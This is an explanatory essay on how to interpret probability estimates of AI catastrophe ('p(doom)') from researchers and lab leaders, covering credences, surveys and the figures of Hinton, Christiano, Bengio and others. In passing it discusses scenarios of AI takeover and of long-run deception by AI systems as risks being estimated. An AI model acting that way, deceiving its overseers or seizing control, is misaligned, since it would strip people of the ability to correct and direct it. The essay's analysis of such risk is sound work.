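# Probability ranges for AI catastrophe stated by lab leaders and researchers

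## What it means to put a probability on AI catastrophe

P(doom) is the informal name for a person's estimate of how likely artificial intelligence is to lead to an existential catastrophe. That usually means human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's control over its future, though speakers differ on what they count as doom. Since 2023, AI researchers, heads of AI companies and commentators have given such estimates in interviews and posts, and many of them give a range. Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, puts the chance at 10 to 20 percent.

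In Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent, the 10 is easy to understand, but it is less clear what the 20 adds. He may be unsure, with 20 as the highest figure he would give. He may have two outcomes in mind and be giving a figure for each. Or he may mean the same thing he would have meant by "about one in seven." A few terms help distinguish these possibilities.

### Credences and bets

A credence is how likely a person thinks something is, as a number from 0 to 100 percent. An insurer can check a credence about house fires against past fires, but there are no past AI catastrophes to check against. One way to define a credence without past cases is to ask how the person would choose between bets. *Alignment report reviewer questions* (Aschenbrenner, 2021) is Aschenbrenner's completed copy of a form that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, sent to reviewers of a report on AI risk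 by Joe Carlsmith, one of its researchers. A footnote in the form illustrates the method with a choice between $10,000 if Kanye West is the next president and $10,000 if a ten-sided die comes up 1. Someone who would choose the die thinks West's chance is less than 10 percent.

That example fixes only a ceiling. To get a full credence, vary the die. If the same person would rather bet on West than on one particular side of a hundred-sided die, their credence lies between 1 and 10 percent, and with more dice one can close in on the figure at which they no longer care which bet they hold. That figure is a point estimate, a single number such as 7 percent. (Human extinction brings the awkward detail that nobody would be around to collect the winnings. One can leave out the money and ask only which of the two the person finds likelier.)

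Hinton's range of "10 to 20 percent" commits him to rating catastrophe as more likely than rolling a 1 on a ten-sided die and less likely than rolling a 1 or a 2. Someone whose credence is exactly 15 percent would make the same two judgments. Interviewers rarely ask about the odds in between, which is the only way to distinguish a person who has a definite credence of 15 percent and is speaking loosely from one who cannot say how catastrophe compares with any odds between 10 and 20 percent.

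Some speakers give only an upper or lower bound. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on aligning AI systems with human values, put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade at greater than 10 percent, which could mean 11 percent or 90 percent. Hubinger specified a time period, but Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave no date with his estimate of about 50 percent for extinction, as *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes.

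The same paper cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI gave 70 percent within three years, assuming no regulation and no coordinated slowdown. This estimate is conditional. His overall probability also depends on how likely he thinks regulation or a slowdown is, and how dangerous he thinks the world would be with either. As a hypothetical example, if he put the chance of regulation or a slowdown at 50 percent and the chance of extinction in that case at 10 percent, his overall probability would be 0.5 × 70 + 0.5 × 10 = 40 percent, and quoting 70 percent as his p(doom) would overstate it by 30 points.

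A probability of catastrophe also depends on which event counts as one. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance of an AI-driven event by the end of 2050 that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster (a person with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave 70 percent. Many people would call such an event a catastrophe, but it is far less severe than extinction, and the probabilities are correspondingly high.

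Despite these gaps, Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers for numbers. It told them that it wanted only a loose sense of where they stood, and that even rough probabilities were preferable to words like "plausible" or "significant risk". This seems right, because two people can agree that a risk is significant when one means 2 percent and the other means 40.

### How likely, and how firmly

Irving compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, according to *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, an article on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. The comparison shows how likely he thinks extinction is, but not how easily he would change his mind.

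Take one coin that you know to be fair, and another from a workshop that makes coins with every possible bias, from always tails to always heads, in equal numbers. Your credence that the fair coin lands heads is 50 percent. Your credence for the workshop coin is also 50 percent, since you have no more reason to expect heads than tails. You should accept the same bets on either. Now toss each of them ten times and suppose that both land heads every time. For the fair coin your credence stays at 50 percent (assuming you really did know it was fair). For the workshop coin, the mathematics gives a simple rule, which goes back to Laplace: after n heads in n tosses, the credence in another head is

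(n + 1) / (n + 2)

You can give a coin a 50 percent chance of landing heads because you know it is fair, or because you know nothing about its bias. If you treat every bias as equally likely in the second case, seeing one head raises your credence to 67 percent, and seeing ten in a row raises it to 92. Your credence in the fair coin stays at 50 percent. You held that credence more firmly, meaning that new evidence or argument would move it less. The technical literature calls this resilience.

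A range for the workshop coin describes its bias. Four fifths of the coins have a bias between 10 and 90 percent, so someone could sensibly report "10 to 90 percent" while still betting at even odds on the toss. AI catastrophe has no bias that repeated trials could measure, so the nearest equivalent is the range where a person thinks their own credence might end up after more evidence. If a researcher is at 15 percent today and expects a year of experiments to leave her at either 10 or 20 percent, with equal chances, she can fairly report "10 to 20 percent."

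A forecaster can also say directly how firm her estimate is, without giving a range. In his answers to the form, Aschenbrenner thought doom substantially less likely than Carlsmith did, and thought the bad scenarios depended on either long-run, correlated deception by AI systems or "foom", a sudden jump in capability. He added that research into how likely those are "could substantially update my probability of AI doom". He was saying that his estimate was not firm, and this is more informative than a second number would have been because it names the evidence that could change his estimate. Two people at 10 percent would take the same bets today, but the one whose figure might move a lot has more reason to fund research before deciding anything.

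### From forum comment to headline

The programmer Tim Tyler seems to have been the first to write "p(doom)", in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years the term was shorthand there and among AI researchers. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of roughly 5 to 50 percent in a question-and-answer session on LessWrong in 2011. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, put the risk at "between 1 and 10%" well before the wider public knew the term.

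The term p(doom) reached the wider public in 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, Hinton left Google and began to warn about AI in May, and in July Yoshua Bengio, another of the field's most prominent scientists, gave an estimate of around 20 percent. By December the business press was explaining p(doom) to its readers. The term returned to the headlines in September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Scribner (2026) reported in *Here's how AI could kill us all* that questions about p(doom) were rising again.

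### What researchers answer when someone asks all of them

Prominent people are a poor sample of the field, so broader surveys are a useful baseline. The research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In the 2023 round, it asked for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. When the question specified a 100-year horizon, the median was the same and the mean was 14.4 percent.

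AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer had doubled to 10 percent, while the mean rose only to 18.3 percent. The mean is much higher than the median because a minority of answers were very high, some of them 100 percent. The commentator Richard Hanania gives the quartiles as 1, 10 and 25 percent, so a quarter of respondents said 1 percent or less and a quarter said 25 percent or more. The fullest press account, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, is consistent with the upper two quartiles. It reports that 51 percent of researchers answered 10 percent or higher and 26 percent answered 25 percent or higher.

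The reliability of these numbers is disputed. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported the objection that the wording of the 2023 question promotes the worry it is supposed to measure. Katja Grace, who has led all four rounds, replied to critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* in October 2025 that misunderstandings had made the method look weaker than it is, though she granted that her group's terse write-up of the 2022 round may have contributed. The critics have a point about wording, at least in general. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but an even chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. AI Impacts could not fully explain the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, lists such framing effects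 among the well-documented biases of expert surveys.

Who answers also matters, probably more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a Harvard event on the subject gave a mean of about 50 percent before the event began. People who attend such an event are not a random sample, and the organisers had also adapted the 2023 question by adding the word "unimpeded" and offering ranges to choose from instead of a blank space. Attendees of a 2026 summit on existential risk, most of whom work on the topic professionally, came out in between.

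| Who answered | Question | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no horizon | 5% | 16.2% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | The same, within 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same, no horizon | 10% | 18.3% |
| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 | 25% | 34% |
| Harvard event audience | Adapted from the 2023 question without a horizon | 40–60% bin | 50.5% |

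The 2024 round also surveyed different researchers from those whose ranges make the news. Portfolio reports that staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, since those companies publish less and less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from. The answers were nearly two years old when they were published.

The middle half of the survey answers, from 1 to 25 percent, measures disagreement among researchers, whereas Hinton's range expresses one person's uncertainty. If half of a hundred researchers were certain the figure was 1 percent and the other half were certain it was 25, the quartiles would be 1 and 25 even though nobody was unsure. If all hundred thought the figure was somewhere between 1 and 25 and each entered 10, the survey would show no spread. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent as his own view. The same two figures are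 the median and upper quartile of the 2024 survey, where they mark off a quarter of the respondents. Hanania concludes from the spread that the field "can't agree on anything". The spread is evidence of disagreement, but it doesn't show how firmly any one researcher holds a number.

### Four readings of a range

What, then, might Hinton's 20 be doing? There are four main candidates, and each suggests a different follow-up question.

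A speaker who gives a range of 10 to 20 percent may not have specified the event. The 10 might refer to extinction and the 20 to any permanent loss of control, or the two figures might be for different dates or different assumptions about regulation. If so, the range should narrow towards a single figure once someone asks about one event by one date, and the speaker may hold each figure very firmly. In a LessWrong post of January 2024, Isaac King criticized talk of p(doom) in general for leaving such details unspecified.

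The speaker may also have mixed in other people's views. An independent impression is the credence a person reaches from the arguments alone, while an all-things-considered estimate also gives weight to what others think. Someone whose own reading of the arguments leads to 50 percent, but who respects colleagues at 1 percent, could reasonably settle on many figures in between. Hinton has said something similar about his own figures. To find a speaker's independent impression, one can ask what number they would give if nobody else had an opinion.

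A very wide range, such as 10 to 90 percent, looks more like a declaration of ignorance. A more precise question wouldn't narrow it, because the speaker thinks nobody has good grounds for confidence either way. A wide range is easiest to hold firmly when it is meant this way.

Last, the speaker may be rounding a rough guess. According to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*, Hinton told the BBC in September 2026 that a 10 percent chance within a decade seemed "not an unreasonable estimate", and also that "Nobody knows how to estimate it". Someone that unsure might say 10 to 20 percent because those are the nearest round numbers, then say 10 or 15 the next time without having changed their mind.

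## Ranges that leave the event, the date or the conditions open

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that studies how to make AI systems do what their developers intend. He has used the range "10 to 20 percent" for two different quantities. On the podcast AXRP (2021), he said he expected misaligned AI to reduce humanity's potential by 10 to 20 percent. In *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There's a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, Al-Sibai quotes him as saying on another podcast in spring 2023 that there was "something like a 10-20 percent chance of AI takeover", with many or most people dead.

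The 2021 figure is an expected loss, meaning the chance of failure multiplied by the damage. If a failure destroyed half of humanity's potential, an expected loss of 10 to 20 percent would imply a 20 to 40 percent chance of failure. Christiano thought the worst possible failure would destroy nearly all of that potential, so the two ranges may be close, but a listener couldn't tell that from the numbers.

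On the 2023 podcast he also put the chance of doom shortly after human-level AI at about fifty-fifty. Some people misread these numbers, so in April 2023 he wrote a post clarifying his views on "doom".

### Christiano's figures of April 2023

Christiano distinguishes several outcomes in the post. He uses "takeover" to mean that AI systems govern the world without sharing our values or caring much about helping us. A takeover in this sense would not necessarily kill anyone. He uses "powerful AI" to mean AI good enough to make human labour obsolete.

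| Event | Probability | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% by AI that humans build, 7% by smarter AI that those systems build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover, 9% for other reasons, such as a more destructive war |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years | 46% | 22% takeover, 9% deaths without a takeover, 15% other ways, such as a permanent dystopia |

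The 22 and the 20 overlap, because a takeover that kills most people counts towards both. Christiano put that overlap at 11, so the chance of a takeover or mass death (or both) is 22 + 20 − 11 = 31 percent. Adding 15 for futures that people ruin in some other way gives 46. It follows that in 26 of the 46 points most people are still alive ten years on. Roughly half of the takeovers kill most people. (Only roughly, because the deaths have a ten-year limit and the takeovers don't, although Christiano thought almost all of the takeover risk fell within the ten years anyway.)

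A journalist could therefore quote Christiano accurately at 11, 20, 22 or 46 percent, and the Independent's headline that May used 50. He could also honestly have said "11 to 46 percent, depending on what you mean". That range would be very wide because it covers different events, not because of doubt about any one of them.

Christiano asked readers to treat the percentages as having 0.5 significant figures, when rounding to one significant figure already turns 22 into 20. He also said that he might give 50 percent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after, sometimes because of new evidence but normally because the numbers only roughly expressed what he believed. One reader suggested that he could report "33 to 66" in such a case, or the average. That range would show how much his answer to a single question varies. His 11 and 46 answer different questions. The 11 is for a takeover that kills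 most people, which is one of the ways of ruining the future that the 46 covers, so it stays the lower number however much his estimates vary.

Only the 15 percent had much to do with his job, he wrote, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that.

An estimate also depends on the conditions it assumes. Christiano's figures allow for the efforts he expects people to make to prevent a disaster. Under the post, he added that if nobody made any effort, the chance of a takeover by AI that humans build would be more like 50 percent than 15. If nobody made an effort for the indefinite future, he would say 80 to 90 percent. He then conceded that "no effort" is not a fully coherent assumption, since it is unclear, for instance, whether a company that fixes a dangerous product because customers complain has made an effort to avoid takeover.

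Christiano's ten-year horizon also has no calendar date, because it starts whenever someone builds powerful AI. Patel's *Paul Christiano — Preventing an AI takeover* gives his 2023 timelines as a 15 percent chance by 2030 and 40 percent by 2040. If those dates refer to the same level of AI, and the danger doesn't depend on when it arrives, the chance that powerful AI arrives by 2040 and most people die within ten years of it is 40 percent of his 20 percent estimate for deaths after powerful AI, or 8 percent. Christiano could therefore have answered 8 percent instead of 20 if someone had asked him in 2023 about deaths by mid-century.

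### A "meaningful risk" in the very near term

In September 2026 Christiano joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's non-profit arm. In his *personal statement on joining the openai board* he warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". The event is reasonably clear, but the horizon is not. Neither the passages that Raj quotes at length in *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks* nor the quotations in Mint's *After Anthropic's Jacob Coxon, OpenAI's new safety hire Paul Christiano warns* contain a probability. Mint does report that his forecast for fully automated AI research ranged from several months to several years.

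Christiano does seem to have given figures that month, though the evidence is second-hand. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which credits Gizmodo, reports that he put catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within one year and 15 percent within three, and called both figures personal judgments. Webtekno's *OpenAI Yönetim Kurulu Üyesinden Korkutan Uyarı* (2026) gives the same figures without naming a source, so both reports may come from one article.

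Shortening this to "4 to 15 percent" would make estimates for two horizons look like uncertainty about one. It would also hide that Christiano expected the danger to grow. A steady risk of 4 percent a year would add up to about 11.5 percent over three years, so to reach 15 percent, the risk in the second and third years has to average almost 6 percent a year.

In November he gave a series of public lectures in Toronto. Christiano and Wiblin (2026) published the text in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He began by saying that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He explained that he hadn't put a number on "high" because there was no quantitative model or set of similar past events to consult, so any number would be subjective. But he said a takeover would be something like a coin flip if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could.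 He hoped the real probability was much lower, because he didn't expect developers to go that fast.

That condition is easily dropped. Rob Wiblin, who interviews researchers for 80,000 Hours, says in his introduction that the risk is perhaps as high as 50 percent without significant additional precautions, but a few lines later he talks of driving "this risk down from 50%". Webtekno applied the 50 percent chance to the next three years, but Christiano had given that period for the "high risk", not for the 50 percent chance.

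His 2023 figure for a world that makes no effort was also 50 percent. The two conditions aren't identical, but his view of how dangerous careless development would be seems to have barely changed in three and a half years. But he now expects the danger much sooner. thezvi (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes him as giving about a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. In 2023 his timelines put only 15 percent on the whole period to 2030. Christiano's greater alarm therefore doesn't imply that he now thinks alignment is harder.

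On the same podcast he described the risk of losing control as "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk over the next year". It is unclear whether this is higher than September's 4 percent, because 4 is nearer to 10 than to 1 as a ratio, and someone who still believed 4 could have said the same thing. His estimate probably did rise, since Infobae reports that his odds of a sustained acceleration in AI progress had risen in two months from 50 percent to about two thirds, though he had low confidence in the data behind this. In his lectures, he saw a serious risk within six to 12 months on the first evening. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that on the second evening he put it within "six to 18 months".

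### Aaronson's definitions and Bengio's inputs

Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, gave a range of 5 to 50 percent in an October 2026 interview and said that it depended on the definition of doom. He was counting all kinds of scenarios in which humans doom themselves and AI plays a causal role. These would include a nuclear war that generals start on bad advice from an AI system, even though that would not be an AI takeover. The 50 percent presumably reflects a broad definition like this one, and the 5 percent a narrow one, such as AI systems killing everyone on their own initiative.

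If so, Aaronson's range should narrow once someone settles the definition. The unsettled definition also makes the range hard to compare with his earlier figure. A list read out on the SSC Podcast (2023) gave his estimate as 2 percent, without specifying an event or a date. He may have become more worried since then, or he may have been answering a narrower question. The same list gives 10 to 20 percent for Christiano, again without specifying an event, and 50 percent "on a somewhat related question" for Holden Karnofsky, then at Open Philanthropy.

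Yoshua Bengio explained where his estimate came from. In 2023 he said, "I got around, like, 20 percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", a remark that appears in If Anyone Builds It's *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the companion site to a book arguing that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Several inputs went into the 20. Bengio thought there was a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within a decade, and a more than 50 percent chance that AI systems, or people using them, would then turn the technology against humanity at scale. Multiplying the two gives

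0.5 × (more than 0.5) = more than 0.25

which is already above 20 percent, and the gap grows if "more than 50" means 60 or 80.

The most likely explanation is that Bengio used other inputs besides these two. An attempt to turn a technology against humanity can fail. If, for illustration, the second input were 80 percent and people had an even chance of fending off the attack, the result would be 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 20 percent. Other combinations also work as long as the remaining inputs multiply to less than 0.8. Bengio's "around, like" also leaves room for rounding. The time horizons make the gap harder to explain, because the 50 percent covers one decade while the 20 percent has no date. Catastrophes from AI that arrives later would add to the total, so the missing inputs would have to be smaller still to bring it back to 20 percent.

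Even with a gap in it, Bengio's breakdown is more useful than a bare 20 percent because a critic can accept one input and reject another. Someone who accepts his other inputs but puts the chance of human-level AI within the decade at 80 percent can scale his estimate up to 32 percent.

### What other speakers left open

Most speakers specify less than Bengio did. The table below quotes nine others and marks what each left out. The six quotations dated before 2026 appear on the If Anyone Builds It page, whose compilers chose people who share their concern. Evan Hubinger's figure is as reported in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and that of Buck Shlegeris, who heads the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, is as reported by Webtekno.

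| Speaker | Date | Words | Event | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg, DeepMind | 2011 | "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%" | Human extinction, as the interviewer defined it | Within a year of roughly human-level AI | "badly done AI" |
| Jan Leike, then at OpenAI | 2023 | "probably the range I would give too", about 10 to 90 percent | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Victoria Krakovna, Google DeepMind | 2023 | "like 20 percent or something" | Her own death from AI | Before 2100 | Not stated |
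| Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI | 2023 | "AI doom is 70% likely" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Dan Hendrycks, Center for AI Safety | 2023 | "p(doom) > 80%" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Emad Mostaque, founder of Stability AI | 2024 | "My P(doom) is 50%" | AI systems "wiping us all out" | Expressly undefined | Partly: "the approach we are taking right now" |
| 15, founder of the website 15.ai | September 2026 | "P(humans are extinct by 2100 due to AI) < 1%" | Human extinction | By 2100 | None; allows for people intervening |
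| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | September 2026 | Over 10 percent (paraphrase) | Human extinction | Within a decade | Not stated |
| Buck Shlegeris, Redwood Research | November 2026 | 20 percent (paraphrase) | Alignment problems make normal life impossible | Within a year | Not stated |

Krakovna's 20 percent was her estimate of how likely she herself was to die from AI before 2100. An engineered pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity could cause such a death without threatening the species. She might also die of something else in 2070, before an AI catastrophe in 2090. Her figure could therefore be higher or lower than her probability of extinction.

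Legg's "badly done AI" is also ambiguous, and the interviewer's question permits two readings. If he assumed that someone builds AI badly, his 5 to 50 percent is a conditional estimate, and his overall estimate would be lower. If he meant only that bad construction would cause the catastrophe, the range is his overall estimate for the period after human-level AI.

These speakers left out the conditions more often than the event or the date. Hubinger specified an event and a time horizon, but his "over 10 percent" could come from someone who expects strict regulation and thinks it will often fail, or from someone who expects no regulation.

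### Unpreventable or merely unprevented

Isaac King's main complaint in his post "Stop talking about p(doom)" is that the term leaves open which outcomes count, over what period and on what assumptions. Suppose someone thinks superintelligent AI has a 10 percent chance of arriving within ten years and a 50 percent chance of arriving this century, and that whenever it arrives it has a 30 percent chance of killing everyone soon afterwards. That person's p(doom) could be 3 percent for the next ten years, 15 percent for this century or 30 percent if superintelligent AI arrives. King also complains that people exchange the numbers partly to signal that they belong to the group that takes AI risk seriously, and that the habit puts off everyone else.

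The If Anyone Builds It page mocks people in Silicon Valley for trading p(doom) figures like baseball cards. It also calls a single probability "defeatist" and favors giving several, each assuming a different response from society. Someone may have a high p(doom) because she thinks the world can't prevent catastrophe, or because she thinks it can but won't. If most people with high figures hold the second view but everyone assumes they hold the first, the figures could discourage efforts that would have worked.

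A single figure can leave out a lot. Suppose, for example, that two hypothetical people both think there is a 40 percent chance that governments make a serious effort to control AI.

| | Catastrophe without the effort | Catastrophe with it | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks the world can't prevent it | 62% | 57% | 60% |
| Thinks the world can but may not | 90% | 15% | 60% |

Both would report a p(doom) of 60 percent. But a serious effort cuts the risk by 5 points on one view and by 75 on the other, so they ought to disagree sharply about whether campaigning for regulation is worthwhile. Christiano's estimates of 15 percent with realistic efforts and 50 percent without any put him some way towards the "can but may not" view. PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI, gives a more explicit example in its *List of p(doom) values*. The list puts its founder,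 Joep Meindertsma, at 40 percent, with a note that the remaining 60 percent "consists largely of 'we can pause'", so his estimate already depends on people doing what he campaigns for.

The objection about preventability seems stronger than the one about baseball cards. People can trade numbers at parties and still mean them, but if a speaker leaves out a condition, listeners can't tell what it was, however sincere the speaker is.

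### Whether a vague number still beats a word

The usual defence is that even an imprecise number is more informative than a word such as "unlikely", which is roughly why Open Philanthropy asked its reviewers for rough probabilities. Christiano's experience supports this. A commenter discussing Carlsmith's *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* recalled that the wording of a 2019 draft by Christiano had led journalists to think he considered a sudden or violent AI takeover relatively unlikely. In 2026, two readers of his statement on joining OpenAI's board disagreed about its tone. One thought he had softened his writing even further, and the other found it "relatively stark and concerned" by his standards. They were trying to infer his credence from his wording, which a figure would have made unnecessary.

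Even a range as wide as Aaronson's 5 to 50 percent rules out one in a thousand, whereas "unlikely" could mean that or one in four. For some decisions the low end of a range is enough. *If Anyone Builds It* objects to p(doom) but says that a 5 percent chance of killing every human being is far more than enough reason to shut the field down. On that view, it hardly matters whether Aaronson's true figure is 5 or 50 percent, as long as he means the chance that everyone dies. If he means something milder, the argument would need a new threshold for that outcome.

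Numbers are also easier to compare than phrases such as "meaningful risk" and "high risk". PauseAI warns that the speakers on its list use different definitions and often give no time horizon, but it ranks them anyway and includes one pull of the trigger in Russian roulette for scale. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, whose two authors disclaim any special knowledge of AI, compares the figures with environmental predictions of catastrophe, where seemingly precise claims rest on assumptions and pathways that need examining. This objection has some force against a bare "70 percent" but much less against Bengio, who gave at least part of his pathway.

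The defence answers people who would rather use adjectives, but it doesn't answer King, whose complaint is about what the number refers to. A speaker can meet that complaint and keep the number by adding a few words, as in "About 20 percent that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, allowing for realistic efforts to prevent it." Christiano gave a version of this estimate and warned that he might say something else the next day.

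## Ranges that mix a speaker's own view with other people's

Even when a question specifies the event, the date and the conditions, a person can honestly answer with either the probability she reaches from the arguments alone or the one she reaches after taking into account informed people who disagree. Geoffrey Hinton's 10 to 20 percent illustrates this because he once gave both answers and explained the difference.

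### "Not inconceivable"

At first Hinton didn't want to give a number. In an interview that CBS published on 25 March 2023, Brook Silva-Braga asked him for the chances of AI wiping out humanity and told him he could laugh the question off. According to the transcript in the forum post *Geoffrey Hinton—Full “not inconceivable” quote*, Hinton said it was "somewhere between, um, naught percent and 100 percent", laughed, and added that it was "not inconceivable" and that this was all he would say.

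News articles quoted only the last phrase, so the post's author transcribed the passage. The author concluded that the interview was weak evidence of Hinton's views, because he might or might not put the chance above 1 percent and might have a substantial figure in mind that he didn't want on the record. The author also thought Hinton worried more about people misusing AI than about well-meaning developers losing control of it, which fits his remarks just before about Putin and autonomous weapons.

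### Two figures in one answer

In June 2024, while taking questions at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, Hinton said he actually thought the existential risk was more than 50 percent, but "I don't say that because there are other people who think it's less". He gave 10 to 20 percent as a plausible figure that "takes into account the opinions of everybody I know".

The figure above 50 percent is his independent impression, and the 10 to 20 percent is his all-things-considered estimate. Someone might want both because they are useful for different questions. Suppose your thermometer reads 25 degrees and five neighbours' thermometers, as far as you know just as good, all read 19. If a neighbour asks for your reading, the answer is 25, but if a visitor asks how warm it is, a better answer is about 20, the average of all six.

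Hinton's words leave some doubt about whether he would bet according to the lower figure. If he really defers to his colleagues, he would rather bet on a fair coin landing heads than on catastrophe. If he still believes his own figure, he would bet on catastrophe, and his 10 to 20 percent is a polite summary of other people's opinions. The second reading seems closer to what he said at METR, since he was explaining why he doesn't *say* 50 percent, and he introduced that figure with "I actually think". But his use of "plausible" supports the first reading, and nobody seems to have asked him which bet he would take.

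### How deferring can produce a range

Suppose that he does defer. As an illustration with invented inputs, let his own view be 55 percent and the average view of the people he knows be 5 percent, and let him take a simple weighted average. If w is the weight he puts on himself, the pooled figure in percent is

w × 55 + (1 − w) × 5 = 5 + 50w

If he gives his own view a weight of 10 percent, his estimate is 10 percent, and if he gives it 30 percent, his estimate is 20 percent. He would choose the lower weight if he thought he was one of ten equally good judges, and the higher one if he trusted himself rather more than that. In this example he has no doubt about his own reading of the arguments or about what his colleagues think, so the range from 10 to 20 percent reflects only his doubt about how far to defer to them.

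This kind of range moves much less than the speaker's own view. If a good argument brought Hinton's own view down from 55 to 35 percent, his range would fall only to 8–14 percent. But if his colleagues' average rose from 5 to 10 percent, his range would rise to 14.5–23.5 percent, even though he had learned nothing new about AI. So someone who follows only his public range could think his own view had hardly changed when it had dropped by 20 points.

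Uncertainty about other people's view can produce the same 10 to 20 percent range. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, the median answer was 5 percent and the mean was 16.2 percent. If Hinton gave his own estimate of 55 percent a weight of 10 percent and everyone else's view the remaining 90 percent, he would get 10 percent using the median and about 20 percent using the mean.

Hinton would also have to decide whose views to include in the average. When the New Statesman asked him in 2023 for the strongest argument against his position, he answered that "Yann thinks its rubbish", referring to Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him and Bengio. LeCun called the alleged threat to humanity "preposterously ridiculous" that year, according to TechSpot, so including him would lower the average. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, says there is no chance of AI destroying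 the world by 2030. Hinton told NDTV that people who see no chance of harm, including Huang, have a large financial interest in not slowing AI down, according to NDTV Profit's *Godfather Of AI Takes On Nvidia's Jensen Huang Playing Down Slowdown Call*. That would be a reason to give Huang's opinion less weight, though a critic could reply that people who campaign about AI risk have interests too.

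The result also depends on the method of averaging. One alternative uses odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A view of 55 percent is odds of about 1.22, and 5 percent is odds of about 0.053. Each is raised to the power of its weight, and the two are multiplied and converted back into a probability. Giving the 55 percent view a weight of 10 or 30 percent then produces about 7 or 12 percent, instead of 10 or 20. This method treats the step from 1 to 2 percent as a large one, so it pulls the result further towards the low estimates. Hinton mentioned neither weights nor a method, and he was probably not calculating anything. But even a careful version of his estimate would depend on the choice of weights and method, which has little to do with AI.

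### "Just a wild guess"

In spring 2025 Hinton gave the same range without mentioning his colleagues, in a CBS interview quoted in Nolan (2025), *‘Godfather of AI’ says AI is like a cute tiger cub*. He first said he thought pretty much all the experts could accept that the probability of AI getting much smarter than people and taking control is "very likely more than 1% and very likely less than 99%". Then he said he unfortunately agreed with Elon Musk, the head of the AI company xAI, that there was "sort of 10% to 20% chance that these things will take over". He called this a "wild guess".

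A viewer would have taken the 10 to 20 percent as Hinton's own estimate, without knowing that he had given a figure above 50 percent ten months earlier. He had already explained at METR why he kept the higher figure to himself, so he was probably repeating the range he had settled on for public use, though his estimate may have dropped in between.

He called his own figure a "wild guess", but on CNN he said the same of everyone who estimates such probabilities, International Business Times reports: "They're just giving you their gut feeling." If so, a pooled figure is an average of gut feelings. Averaging cancels out errors that differ from person to person, but not errors that everyone shares, and AI researchers have mostly learned from the same systems and papers.

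By then he was clearer about which event he meant. Talking to the podcaster Steven Bartlett in 2025, he separated the risk of people misusing AI from the risk of AI "getting super smart and deciding it doesn't need us". According to the transcript published by The Singju Post, he said he talks mainly about the second risk because many people ask whether it is real. He said it was, and that "we don't know how much of a risk it is". Two years earlier, the forum author had heard nearly the opposite emphasis.

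### Newsnight and after

On 9 September 2026, the day after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Victoria Derbyshire interviewed Hinton on the BBC's Newsnight. According to NDTV Profit's *'10% Doesn't Seem Unreasonable'*, she asked if he would put the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years above 10 percent. The 10 percent figure and the ten-year period came from Evan Hubinger, the Anthropic researcher who had publicly agreed with Coxon. So Hinton was responding to Hubinger's number when he called 10 percent "not an unreasonable estimate" and said nobody knows how to estimate the chance.

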